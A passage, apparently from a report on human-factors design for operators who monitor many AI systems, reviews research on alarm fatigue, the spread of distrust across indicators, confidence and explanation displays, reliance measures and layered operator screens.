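The loss is far greater when true alarms are rare. In the invented example, the rule that raised an alarm after one breach gave 88 alarms a shift, of which 1.8 were true. An operator who responded to a random 2% of them would act on a true alarm only about once every 28 shifts. The rule that waited for two breaches gave only 1.62 true alarms a shift, but 65% of its alarms were true. The same kind of operator would respond to 65% of these alarms, and so act on about one true alarm every shift. With the second rule, the software catches a tenth fewer faults, but the operator deals with almost 30 times as many.

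Real operators look at an alarm's priority, remember what happened last time and may glance at the system before deciding which alarms to answer. The calculation assumes that none of this helps them, so their choices are no better than random. It also assumes that the checks are independent. If they weren't, far fewer of the two-breach alarms would be true.

Hospital staff are a good test of how operators respond to needless alarms, because bedside monitors raise so many. In a study published in 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which monitors raised 5,070 alarms. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward required no action. When an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, nurses took longer to respond the more needless alarms that patient's monitor had raised in the previous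 two hours.

This is usually called "alarm fatigue," but tiredness is only one possible explanation. A nurse who has checked the same child eight times without finding a problem may reasonably decide that the ninth alarm can wait. The nurse may also have been busier during those two hours, since the researchers observed normal work and did not assign alarm rates at random. Whatever the cause, a child whose monitor often raises needless alarms will wait longer when something is wrong.

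### Using a good aid too little

Reducing false alarms doesn't guarantee that operators will make full use of an alarm system. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students act as quality inspectors in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019). Half of the products were faulty, and the students judged whether each one was from the lengths of bars in a picture. They worked first alone and then with an aid that recommended "Sort out" or "Pass".

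Half of the students had an aid that was better at the task than they were, and half had one that was worse. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right. The table gives the resulting sensitivity (d′) and the approximate share of correct decisions each value implies without response bias.

| Who decides | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 1.79 | 81% |
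| Better aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| Student with better aid, with feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Student with better aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 84% |
| Worse aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Student with worse aid, with or without feedback | 1.6 | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone, though they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Feedback nearly closed that gap. A training session alone was not enough, since all the students had already done 80 practice trials with the aid and with feedback.

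The students with the worse aid made the opposite mistake of following it when they should have ignored it. They did this often enough to do worse than they had alone, and feedback did not help. A weak aid can still be useful if it errs on different cases than the person does. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend pairing people with an aid only when their abilities complement each other in this way.

One theory holds that people follow an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.48 out of 5 and their trust in the better aid at 3.35, although the aid was clearly more accurate than they were. This overconfidence could explain why they used the better aid too little. It doesn't explain why they also made the mistake of using the worse aid, which they trusted less than themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the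 job as teamwork, so they give even a poor partner some say and want to contribute even when a good partner would do better without them.

Feedback after every decision is rarely possible with AI systems, because the correct answers often arrive late. Designers could instead mix in past cases with known answers, clearly marked as practice. The students also saw faults far more often than real operators do. An operator who sees two faults a shift will learn how reliable an alarm is much more slowly than someone who sees a hundred in an hour.

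### When one aid among several is unreliable

The operator in the invented example depends on many indicators, and some will be less reliable than others. If one proves unreliable, the operator might lose trust only in that one, which researchers call component-specific trust. The operator might instead treat the indicators as one unit and lose trust in all of them, which is called system-wide trust. Lee and See's term "specificity" describes the same distinction.

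In studies from 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. People's trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others. In Ross's *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (2008), participants searched a building with the help of two robots or human teammates. They could tell which of the two was more reliable, but the reliability of one still biased how much they trusted and relied on the other.

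*Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) tested the two kinds of trust directly. Its 36 participants steered a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids had different reliabilities. A later paper from the same research group, *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), gives these as 100%, 85% or 75%. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability rather than judge each aid separately.

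With only two gauges, one bad aid makes up half of the system, so in 2010 Rice and Geels used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also dropped the steering task, in case people had generalised from one aid to the others only because they were busy. The bad aid now missed faults instead of raising false alarms. People still based their trust on the system as a whole rather than on each aid.

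*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also reports a four-gauge experiment, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. The abstract doesn't describe a comparison of false alarms with misses, though the title suggests one. Information about the aids and feedback on their performance improved overall results, but how often participants agreed with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust.

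*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) compared false alarms with misses in an experiment with eight gauges. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the perfect aids, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark published a journal article on the subject the same year, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*.

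Surprisingly, one bad aid among eight still had an effect. Operators experience the alarms that sound, and a single bad indicator can produce most of them. If operators instead averaged reliability across the aids, one aid at 70% would lower the average to 85% when paired with one perfect aid, but only to 96% among seven perfect aids. Among 39 perfect aids, the average would stay above 99%, and hardly anyone would notice the bad one.

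Suppose the 40 indicators that may raise alarms in the invented example all follow the two-breach rule, with independent checks, and suppose they still catch 81% of the two faults a shift. The operator gets 1.62 true alarms and 0.29 false ones a shift, so 85% are true. Now one indicator goes wrong and adds ten false alarms a shift:

1.62 ÷ (1.62 + 0.29 + 10) = 0.14, or 14%

An operator who judged all alarms together and responded to 14% of them would ignore about six of every seven alarms from the 39 reliable indicators.

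### Surveys about aircraft and cars

Rice and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In an online survey, 94 people imagined a flight. Those who imagined that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake reported less trust in the mask system and also in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video. In a second survey, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, in some cases with a faulty low-fuel light, and the results were similar.

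The effects were large, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors in the analysis are set aside) of 0.37 for the flight and 0.33 for the car. Both figures include the device that failed, so they overstate how far distrust spread to the other devices. They are also based on what people said about an imagined event rather than on their actual behavior.

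Gender, age and income did not predict who lost trust in the other devices. The only useful predictor was how negatively people said they feel when automation fails, and it explained just 21% of the variation in the first survey and 18% in the second.

Distrusting other components after one fails can be reasonable. An airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its flaps, and the survey respondents knew nothing else about the aircraft. The distrust in the eight-gauge experiment is more troubling, because the other seven aids were perfect and participants could see them perform.

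Whether one AI system's failure is a reason to distrust another depends on what the systems share. Suppose system A starts giving bad results, and half of such failures come from a data feed that it shares with system B. The chance that B is also failing is then at least 50%, and the operator should distrust B until someone checks the feed. System C has its own feed and a different model, so A's failure is little evidence that C is failing. To respond appropriately, the operator needs to know which systems share a feed.

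### Thirteen fighter pilots

The best-known evidence against system-wide trust comes from a US Air Force flight simulator experiment. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes the experiment, which Joseph Lyons and four colleagues published as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* "Pull-down" is another name for the spread of distrust. Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots each flew six missions in a realistic cockpit, directing four uncrewed aircraft. One aircraft made an error in four of the missions, and none did in the other two.

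The faulty aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, though the pilots reported that monitoring the faulty aircraft took more mental effort. The researchers also varied whether the four aircraft were of the same type, to see whether a mixed group would keep distrust from spreading, but this made no significant difference.

Expertise may be the reason, since fighter pilots regularly judge individual wingmen and instruments, while most participants in the gauge experiments were students who had known the equipment for less than an hour. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, point out that three of the few earlier studies to find component-specific trust, including both by Lee and Moray, ran over several days. Months of experience with the same AI systems might therefore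 keep an operator from distrusting every indicator because one is unreliable. But nobody has separated the effects of long practice from those of professional expertise.

The realism of the task may also have helped. An aircraft that lags behind its formation is easy to see as a separate object with a problem, unlike one of eight similar gauges. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a presentation Mator and Piper gave while the experiment was under way, describes this error, in which the aircraft fell behind and then corrected itself. A pilot who did not report it within 20 seconds heard about it over the headset. Pilots therefore always knew which aircraft had gone wrong, and the error was mild. An AI system that gives wrong answers with no visible sign of error is harder to single out.

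With only 13 pilots, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the surveys, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. A simple comparison of each pilot's trust under two conditions would have only about a 38% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (an average change of half a standard deviation). For an 80% chance, the effect would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations. Several missions per pilot make the measurements more precise but don't make up for the small sample.

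At the end of each mission, pilots had to choose one of the four aircraft to attack a target. Their choices could show whether they avoided the faulty aircraft, but not whether they trusted all four less, so evidence on the spread of distrust had to come mainly from their ratings. Lyons told Dolan that the finding needs replication with other people and in other fields.

### Two later experiments

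Jackson's (2026) Old Dominion University thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, again found system-wide trust. Participants monitored two drones while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. The study compared reliabilities of 60% and 90%, and false alarms with misses. Participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other drone had low reliability. The drones were separate vehicles, like the fighter pilots' aircraft, so visibly separating the machines is not enough to prevent the effect. As in Keller and Rice's experiment, though, the unreliable drone was half of what participants were judging.

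Lopez and colleagues tried to prevent it by giving each part of a system its own identity. In their experiment, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or through a voice assistant. The controls in all four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room control worked only 60% of the time. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different named voice for each room. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

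| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, students lost trust only in the living room, but with one voice they also gained trust in the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a fault in one part changed opinions of the rest. This loosely fits the definition, but in the gauge experiments it was distrust that spread. The living room may have made the other rooms look good by contrast. Since the controls in those other rooms were perfect, trust of 65 was closer to appropriate than trust of 43.

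The voices also had no significant effect on what students did. In both groups combined, students used the living-room control less and the others more. The task was easy and had no time pressure, and students could always set the lights themselves. A control room operator with 20 systems often can't take over by hand, so the results may not apply there.

People may differ in how they react. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes a study that looked for individual patterns in how people judged one automated agent in the presence of another. Depending on the person, an opinion of one agent might shift their opinion of the other in the same direction, shift it in the opposite direction, or leave it unchanged. A group average could hide these differences because opposite reactions would cancel out.

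### Repairing indicators and keeping their records separate

On balance, the evidence suggests that when people are new to a system, one unreliable aid lowers their trust in the others, especially when the aids look alike. Whether this also happens with experienced operators is an open question. Measures that stop distrust from spreading are useful either way, because an unreliable indicator wastes the operator's time even if trust in the others holds.

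The most important step is to repair a bad indicator quickly or stop it from raising alarms. A site might decide that any indicator with three false alarms in a shift goes to an engineer the same day. Until the repair, the display should mark the indicator as out of service, so the operator knows to check that AI system some other way. A blank space or a green light would suggest that all is well. Removing the alarm ends its false alarms but also means it can't warn of real problems, so someone has to decide who will make the other checks and how often.

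The finding that false alarms spread more distrust than misses also affects where a team should set its limits. A false alarm wastes time and also makes operators somewhat less responsive to every other alarm. A team that counts only the wasted time will set its limits too close to normal operation. Nobody has measured this drop in responsiveness in a real control room, so teams can't yet estimate it reliably.

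The display should show which systems share a data feed, a model or a supplier, so that when one fails, the operator can see which others to suspect and which to keep using. Grouping related systems on the screen is one way to do this, but grouping them only by their location in the building could spread distrust to systems with nothing in common. In some plants, the process is safe only if every part works, and Lopez and colleagues note that designers might then want operators to stop using everything once one part fails.

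Each indicator should also have its own track record, such as "9 of the last 12 alarms were true", which requires someone to record what the operator found after each alarm. The counts will be small, and 9 out of 12 is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 47% to 91%. Sound indicators also seldom raise alarms. In the invented example, 40 of them raise a total of 1.91 alarms a shift, so each goes off about once in 21 shifts and would need about 250 shifts to collect 12 alarms. Combining the records of all 20 systems would be quicker, but it would hide the one bad indicator that the operator needs to know about. Engineers can add to these records by running the alarm on stored data that includes known faults and labelling those results as tests.

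A track record alone probably won't stop one bad indicator from reducing trust in the others. In the four-gauge experiment, feedback improved performance but didn't end system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues describe the same outcome in a 2016 experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, where feedback on each component kept people from trusting all components equally, but one bad component still reduced trust in the good ones. Making the components look different didn't solve the problem in a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, where people showed system-wide trust towards four drones with different colours, sizes and wing shapes, just as they did towards four similar ones. Distinct names and records are worth having because they are easy to add and help operators report which indicator went wrong, but the faulty indicator still needs to be repaired.

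## Showing how confident an AI system is in a single output

A track record covers weeks, but an operator often has to decide about a single output, such as whether to let one scan result go out or send it to a radiologist first. Many AI systems attach a confidence to each output. Designers can show it in several forms, or leave it out and show the reasons for the output instead. It seems obvious that operators who can see confidence will decide better, but experiments disagree about this, even where the stated confidence matched how often the system was right. (On a real site, engineers have to confirm that match first.)

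### Forms of display

A percentage is the most precise way to show confidence. Operators can use it to put the most doubtful outputs first, and engineers can compare it with results. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* examined a tool that showed people the probability of dangerous weather on a flight path. The squared error of their judgements was 41% lower with the most accurate version than with no tool, but only 7% lower with a version closer to present-day forecasts. Even with the most accurate version, people's judgements were much less well calibrated than the tool's probabilities.

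Words are quicker to read, but their meaning depends on the system behind them. For a simulated baggage check, Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, used an aid with four messages. The settings imply these chances that a bag contained a forbidden item:

| Message | Aid right 70% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 69% | 89% |
| Warning | 41% | 43% |
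| Possible safe | 20% | 22% |
| Safe | 9% | 2% |

A bag labelled "Safe" by the weaker aid was several times as likely to hold a weapon or blade as one labelled "Safe" by the stronger aid. For an operator monitoring 20 AI systems from different suppliers, "high confidence" could mean something different for each system.

A coloured band can be tied to what the operator should do, such as green for release and amber for check. The boundary then follows from costs. If a check always finds an error, it is worthwhile when:

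(1 − confidence) × cost of an error that gets through > cost of a check

Suppose a check takes three minutes and a missed error causes an hour of extra work. The boundary is then 95%. If a designer chose 90% because it is a round number, an output with 92% confidence would go unchecked. Skipping that check would save three minutes but add an average of 4.8 minutes of extra work.

A trend line shows whether confidence is rising or falling, which is useful when a system repeatedly judges the same thing, such as whether ice is building up on a wing. It is little use for scans of different patients, because the system's confidence in one patient's result has no bearing on the next.

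Graded alarms, which researchers call likelihood alarms, have more than two states. The operator might see "normal", "possible fault" and "fault". These alarms suit someone who is busy with another task and has to decide whether to interrupt it.

The alternative to all of these is transparency, where the display shows what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. A good explanation may reveal a mistake, whereas a confidence display can only warn the operator that the output may be wrong. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, notes that how much explanations help depends largely on whether people can use them to verify the output.

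### Accurate confidence that did not help

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports the most direct test of confidence and transparency together. In the experiment, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission. They compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, using weights that changed from mission to mission, and allowed for conditions such as rain. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Each student made 200 decisions, with up to 25 seconds for each, and learned afterwards whether they and the aid had been right.

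For 67 of the students, each recommendation came with a label, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told these students that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which was accurate. Out of every 100 recommendations, 45 of the 50 labeled "highly confident" were right, as were 30 of the 50 labeled "somewhat confident". The other 64 students saw no labels.

The labels made no overall difference. Sensitivity (d′), which here measures how well students told right advice from wrong, was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without. Decision time, workload and trust did not differ significantly either. Yet the students who had labels clearly used them:

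| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

A negative c means a tendency to agree. The higher label made students more willing to agree and about 1.7 seconds faster, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. The two labels were equally common, so their effects roughly cancelled out. The 64% figure is rough because each student saw only ten pieces of wrong advice with the higher label.

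It would be easy to conclude that the students trusted the higher label too much. But they made the right choice on about 88% of those trials, and accepting every recommendation would have given them 90%. Signal detection theory gives the best amount of leaning:

best c = ln(K × (1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

Here p is the probability that the advice is right, and K is the harm from accepting wrong advice divided by the harm from rejecting right advice. If both mistakes are equally harmful, K is 1. The best c is then about −0.22 for the lower label, almost exactly the students' value, and −1.2 for the higher label, more than twice their value. If accepting wrong advice is nine times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the best c for the higher label is zero, and the students were much too inclined to accept the advice. So a designer can't judge whether a confidence display causes too much agreement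 without knowing how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Pilots who did benefit

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, got a better result with 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw its confidence updated continually, on a display that Taylor describes as showing the current level and recent history.

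The pilots who saw updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Tatasciore and colleagues report that the pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice. This discarded some correct advice, but the aid was right on only 25% of low-confidence trials, compared with 89% of high-confidence trials. A pilot who always did the opposite of low-confidence advice would therefore have been right about three times in four. The same strategy would have worked poorly for the students, because their low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time.

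Another icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two displays with 27 pilots. The status display described the icing, and the command display gave the pilot an instruction. Both helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. For an AI output of doubtful accuracy, a message that describes the problem, such as "image unlike the training scans", is therefore safer than a command such as "reject".

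### Graded alarms and graded advice

Graded alarms, which have more than two states, have a mixed record too. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) had people respond to alarms while doing a second task. Only some of them could check the alarms against the raw data. People trusted the system more, complied more and did better at both tasks with graded alarms than with two-state alarms. Checking the raw data improved responses to both kinds of alarm. It hurt performance on the second task only with two-state alarms, presumably because people with graded alarms knew which ones to spend time on.

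Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared two-state alarms with three- and four-stage ones. Tatasciore and colleagues count this among the studies that favour graded alarms. However, in a dissertation on cockpit traffic displays, Colcombe found that lowering the alarm threshold produced more false alarms and worsened people's performance on their other tasks, and that three-stage alerts did not make up for this.

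Zhou's baggage experiment even found that the four messages hurt performance when the aid was right 90% of the time. Students who saw them had a d′ of 1.87, well below the 2.56 of the aid working alone, while students who saw only "Danger" and "Safe" did slightly better than the aid. The two kinds of alarm did not differ significantly when the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time. Each group had just six students, so the result is only a reason to test graded messages on a highly reliable system.

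Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley tested graded advice in a much simpler task, in which people decided whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), people used an aid that was right 93% of the time and gave either a plain answer or a numerical rating of the strength of the evidence. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis that covers this work, reports that people did about equally well with both, and in both cases much worse than they could have.

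If a person and an aid make unrelated errors, and the person weighs the aid's graded evidence perfectly, the best they can achieve together is:

combined d′ = √(person's d′² + aid's d′²)

Someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8 is right about 82% of the time alone. An aid that is right 93% of the time has a d′ of about 2.95, so together they could reach a d′ of 3.46 and be right 96% of the time. People fell well short of such benchmarks. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley then tried other formats, including percentages and odds such as 39 to 1, but none improved how people used the aid.

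By the same formula, a weak aid can add only a little. An aid that is right 60% of the time has a d′ of about 0.5, and even perfect use of it would raise the same person's accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.5%. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's discrimination, but a 60%-reliable aid did not.

### Why the results disagree

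One possible explanation is that confidence separated right outputs from wrong ones better for the pilots than for the students. The students' two labels meant that the advice was right 90% or 60% of the time, so accepting it was the best guess either way. The pilots' low-confidence advice was usually wrong, so a different action was the better choice. Another possible explanation is how much other evidence people had. The students could work out the right vehicle for themselves, and they chose correctly on about 83% of practice trials before they had any aid.

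We can estimate how much each of these matters by calculating what a perfect operator would gain. The table below assumes that outputs are split evenly between two confidence levels, that the operator knows how accurate each level is, and that all mistakes are equally serious. The figures are the share of correct decisions, first without confidence shown and then with it.

| | Levels right 90% and 60% of the time | Levels right 89% and 25% of the time |
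|---|---|---|
| Operator has no other evidence | 75% → 75% | 57% → 82% |
| Operator judges as well as the students (d′ of 1.98) | 87% → 89% | 84% → 90% |

With labels like those the students saw, even someone who used them perfectly would gain less than two percentage points. An experiment could easily miss so small a benefit, especially since real people don't use confidence perfectly. With levels like those the pilots saw, a perfect user would gain about six points if they had good evidence and 25 if they had none. Separation therefore explains much of why the two experiments disagree. It can't explain Bartlett and McCarley's results, because their graded ratings carried useful extra information that people failed to use.

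Whether the operator has other evidence matters less consistently. Confidence helps operators with no other evidence far more in the right-hand column, but doesn't help them at all in the left-hand column. Wiczorek and Manzey varied access to other evidence directly, and people did best with graded alarms when they could also check the raw data. Access to other evidence is therefore no reason to remove confidence from the screen. Confidence may be most useful for deciding when to look at that evidence.

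Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that time pressure determines whether people benefit from seeing confidence. Their students had a single task, as did Bartlett and McCarley's participants, so they could examine every case. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants had another task, and a grade helped them decide what to skip. This explanation fits the main positive results, since the pilots also had an aircraft to fly. But Colcombe's participants had a second task too, and three-stage alerts did not stop the extra false alarms from disrupting it. Being busy gives people a reason to use confidence but doesn't ensure that they benefit from it. No experiment has varied separation, other evidence and time pressure together, so this ranking of the explanations is provisional.

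People may also stop looking at a confidence display. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), Okamura and Yamada had people inspect roads for potholes, using either a drone's automatic inspection or their own judgement. When the weather turned bad, a displayed reliability indicator dropped sharply. People who got no further prompt kept using the automatic inspection as often as before, although they would have done better themselves. Groups that received an extra cue when the software detected this overtrust were better at distinguishing potholes from sound road, most clearly with a verbal cue, though their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. To detect overtrust, software has to estimate how well the person would do alone, which is feasible for potholes but much harder for an operator with 20 different AI systems.

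### Explaining the output instead

Tatasciore and colleagues tested transparency in the same experiment. Every student made 100 decisions with a basic display of how the aid weighed travel time, fuel use and ease of discovery. For the other 100, the screen also showed how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked rain, for example, its chart had no rain symbol.

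The fuller display improved decisions. Students accepted 91% of the right advice with it, compared with 87% with the basic display and confidence labels, and 85% with the basic display and no labels. (One summary table in the paper appears to swap the two displays' hit rates.) Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15. Correct decisions took about a second less, students found the work slightly easier, and they trusted the aid more.

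But students rejected only 73% of wrong advice with the fuller display, compared with 72% before, even though the aid's mistakes were now visible. Almost all of the improvement came from accepting more good advice. Students also leaned further towards agreement, with c moving from −0.25 to −0.39. By the formula above, with advice right 75% of the time and both kinds of error equally bad, the best value was between −0.5 and −0.6, so this shift was in the right direction, though it might be the wrong direction for a system whose errors could injure someone.

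The researchers expected low confidence to prompt students to study the explanation more closely, so that showing both would work better than showing either alone, but they found no sign of this. Reviews of other experiments, including some with professionals in nuclear control rooms and ship navigation, mostly favour transparency. There are exceptions, such as a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which found that more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

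### Measuring appropriate reliance

Response bias shows which way people lean, but not whether they change their minds at the right moments. To find that out, researchers ask people to decide once before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this in 2022. Both use only the cases in which exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at first:

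relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative positive self-reliance (RSR) = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose an operator reviews 20 alerts. On six of them, the operator is wrong at first and the AI is right. The operator switches to the AI's answer on three of these, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 0.5. On five others, the operator is right at first and the AI is wrong. The operator keeps the right answer on only one of these, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 0.2. Following the AI's advice has therefore corrected three decisions and made four wrong. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Reliance is fully appropriate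 when both are 1.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to compare ways of explaining an AI system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants, who all had some experience with AI, each reviewed 20 alerts, and the system was right on 14. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another had a dashboard that showed which data had influenced the verdict, what would have changed it, and the effect of altering a value. The third could ask a language model about the same information. The researchers chose alerts on which the system's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, so that participants would have to use the explanations.

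| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation helped overall because people deferred to the AI more often when it was right, though they also deferred more often when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer and used the conversational version kept their answer only about one time in nine. Accepting every verdict would have scored 70%, so people who used the conversational version added almost nothing to the AI's verdicts.

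Participants rated the conversation as slightly more useful than the dashboard, and their trust in the two was nearly identical, at 4.23 and 4.20. A designer who relied on questionnaires would have chosen the conversation and missed the drop in self-reliance. But the evidence against the conversation is weaker than it looks in the table. With 19 people in each group, only six wrong verdicts and large differences between individuals, the gap in RSR between the dashboard and the conversation could be chance, though the drop in RSR from the verdict-only group is more convincing.

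Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people check a particular piece of evidence before they can confirm an answer. These checks take time, so they make most sense for outputs where a mistake would be serious. Asking for a first opinion is not enough, since these participants all gave one and many still abandoned it when it was right.

### What paper-mill operators wanted

Most of these experiments used students or other people new to the task. Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) instead worked with operators at a Swedish paper mill for their Chalmers master's thesis, *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*. They designed a screen for an AI system that forecasts the brightness of bleached pulp. The screen shows confidence as a percentage with a gauge, and the forecast as a line with a blurred band around it. Operators can also see which measurements the forecast is based on, read why confidence is low,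 try different inputs, and open a separate view of past forecasts and actual results.

When four operators tried the prototype, most understood the band as a margin of error, but one did not know what the colours around the line meant. One said the confidence figure meant little without context. Operators wanted to know whether the forecast was within the acceptable range for the pulp, and whether low confidence came from too little data, a seasonal change in the wood or a badly calibrated sensor. All four valued the record of past forecasts. But in earlier interviews, one operator had warned that such a record could create a false sense of security because conditions in the mill always change.

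The prototype showed 42% confidence, which most of the operators took as the chance that the forecast would match the result. For a quantity such as brightness, that chance depends on how close the forecast must be to count as a match. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a forecast with a 42% chance of being within one point of the true brightness has a 73% chance of being within two points and a 90% chance of being within three. A display should therefore give the range together with the percentage, preferably the range that matters for the product.

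The operators rated the display at about 1 on a scale from −2 to 2, but Ljungberg and Kjellberg did not measure whether it improved decisions. Four people's opinions are useful for finding confusing features, such as the coloured band, but can't show that the display works. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people rated the conversation slightly higher than the dashboard but made no better decisions with it.

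### Matching the display to the decision

In the invented example, a low-confidence output produces an alert, and the operator sends that output to a human reviewer. A band with two states, "release" and "review", is enough. The percentage and the reasons can appear when the operator opens the case. "Review" is a better label than "low confidence", which might lead operators to reject outputs that are usually right.

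Other conditions require other displays. Some of the advice in this table is based on arithmetic or a single experiment, so a site should test it before adopting it.

| Condition | Display | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence does not match results on the site's own cases | No confidence; show the evidence the operator needs to check the output | Mismatched confidence misleads whoever acts on it |
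| The operator would do the same at every confidence level | No confidence on the operator's screen; keep it for engineers | Arithmetic; Tatasciore and colleagues found no net benefit |
| Low-confidence outputs are mostly wrong and there is no time to check | Band or word tied to a fixed action, such as holding the result | McGuirl and Sarter's pilots; arithmetic |
| Low-confidence outputs are often right and the operator can check them | "Review" label, with the evidence beside it | Wiczorek and Manzey, for alarms |
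| The operator is busy with another task | Graded alarm, tested against a two-state one | Mixed: Wiczorek and Manzey for, Colcombe against |
| The system keeps judging the same changing situation | Current confidence with its recent trend | McGuirl and Sarter, who did not test the trend separately |
| The output is a forecast of a quantity | Range with its probability, marked against the acceptable limits | Comments from four paper-mill operators |
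| Accepting a wrong output would do serious harm | Explanation, plus a required check of one piece of raw evidence | Nguyen and colleagues propose the check but did not test it |

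## Arranging many indicators on one screen

While the operator in the invented example checks one doubtful output, the other 19 AI systems keep running. The operator's screen has to show 60 indicators, three for each system, and provide a quick way to reach the other 60. Process plants have far more measurements, so their designers divide the measurements among several levels of screens.

### Four levels of screens

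ISA-101, the International Society of Automation's standard for operator screens, describes up to four levels of screens. EPRI's *Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009), from a research institute of the US electricity industry, explains what each level is for. Level 1 is an overview of everything one operator is responsible for. Level 2 has a control screen for each unit of the plant, Level 3 shows a unit in close detail, and Level 4 is for troubleshooting. An operator who notices a problem on the overview opens the lower levels to find its cause.

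The 120 indicators might fit into these levels as follows:

| Level | Covers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 20 systems | One row per system, with its state, share of low-confidence outputs, share of inputs outside the expected range, and recent accuracy |
| 2 | One system | The same three indicators with their trends over the shift, controls to hold results or stop the system, and a list of systems that share its data feed |
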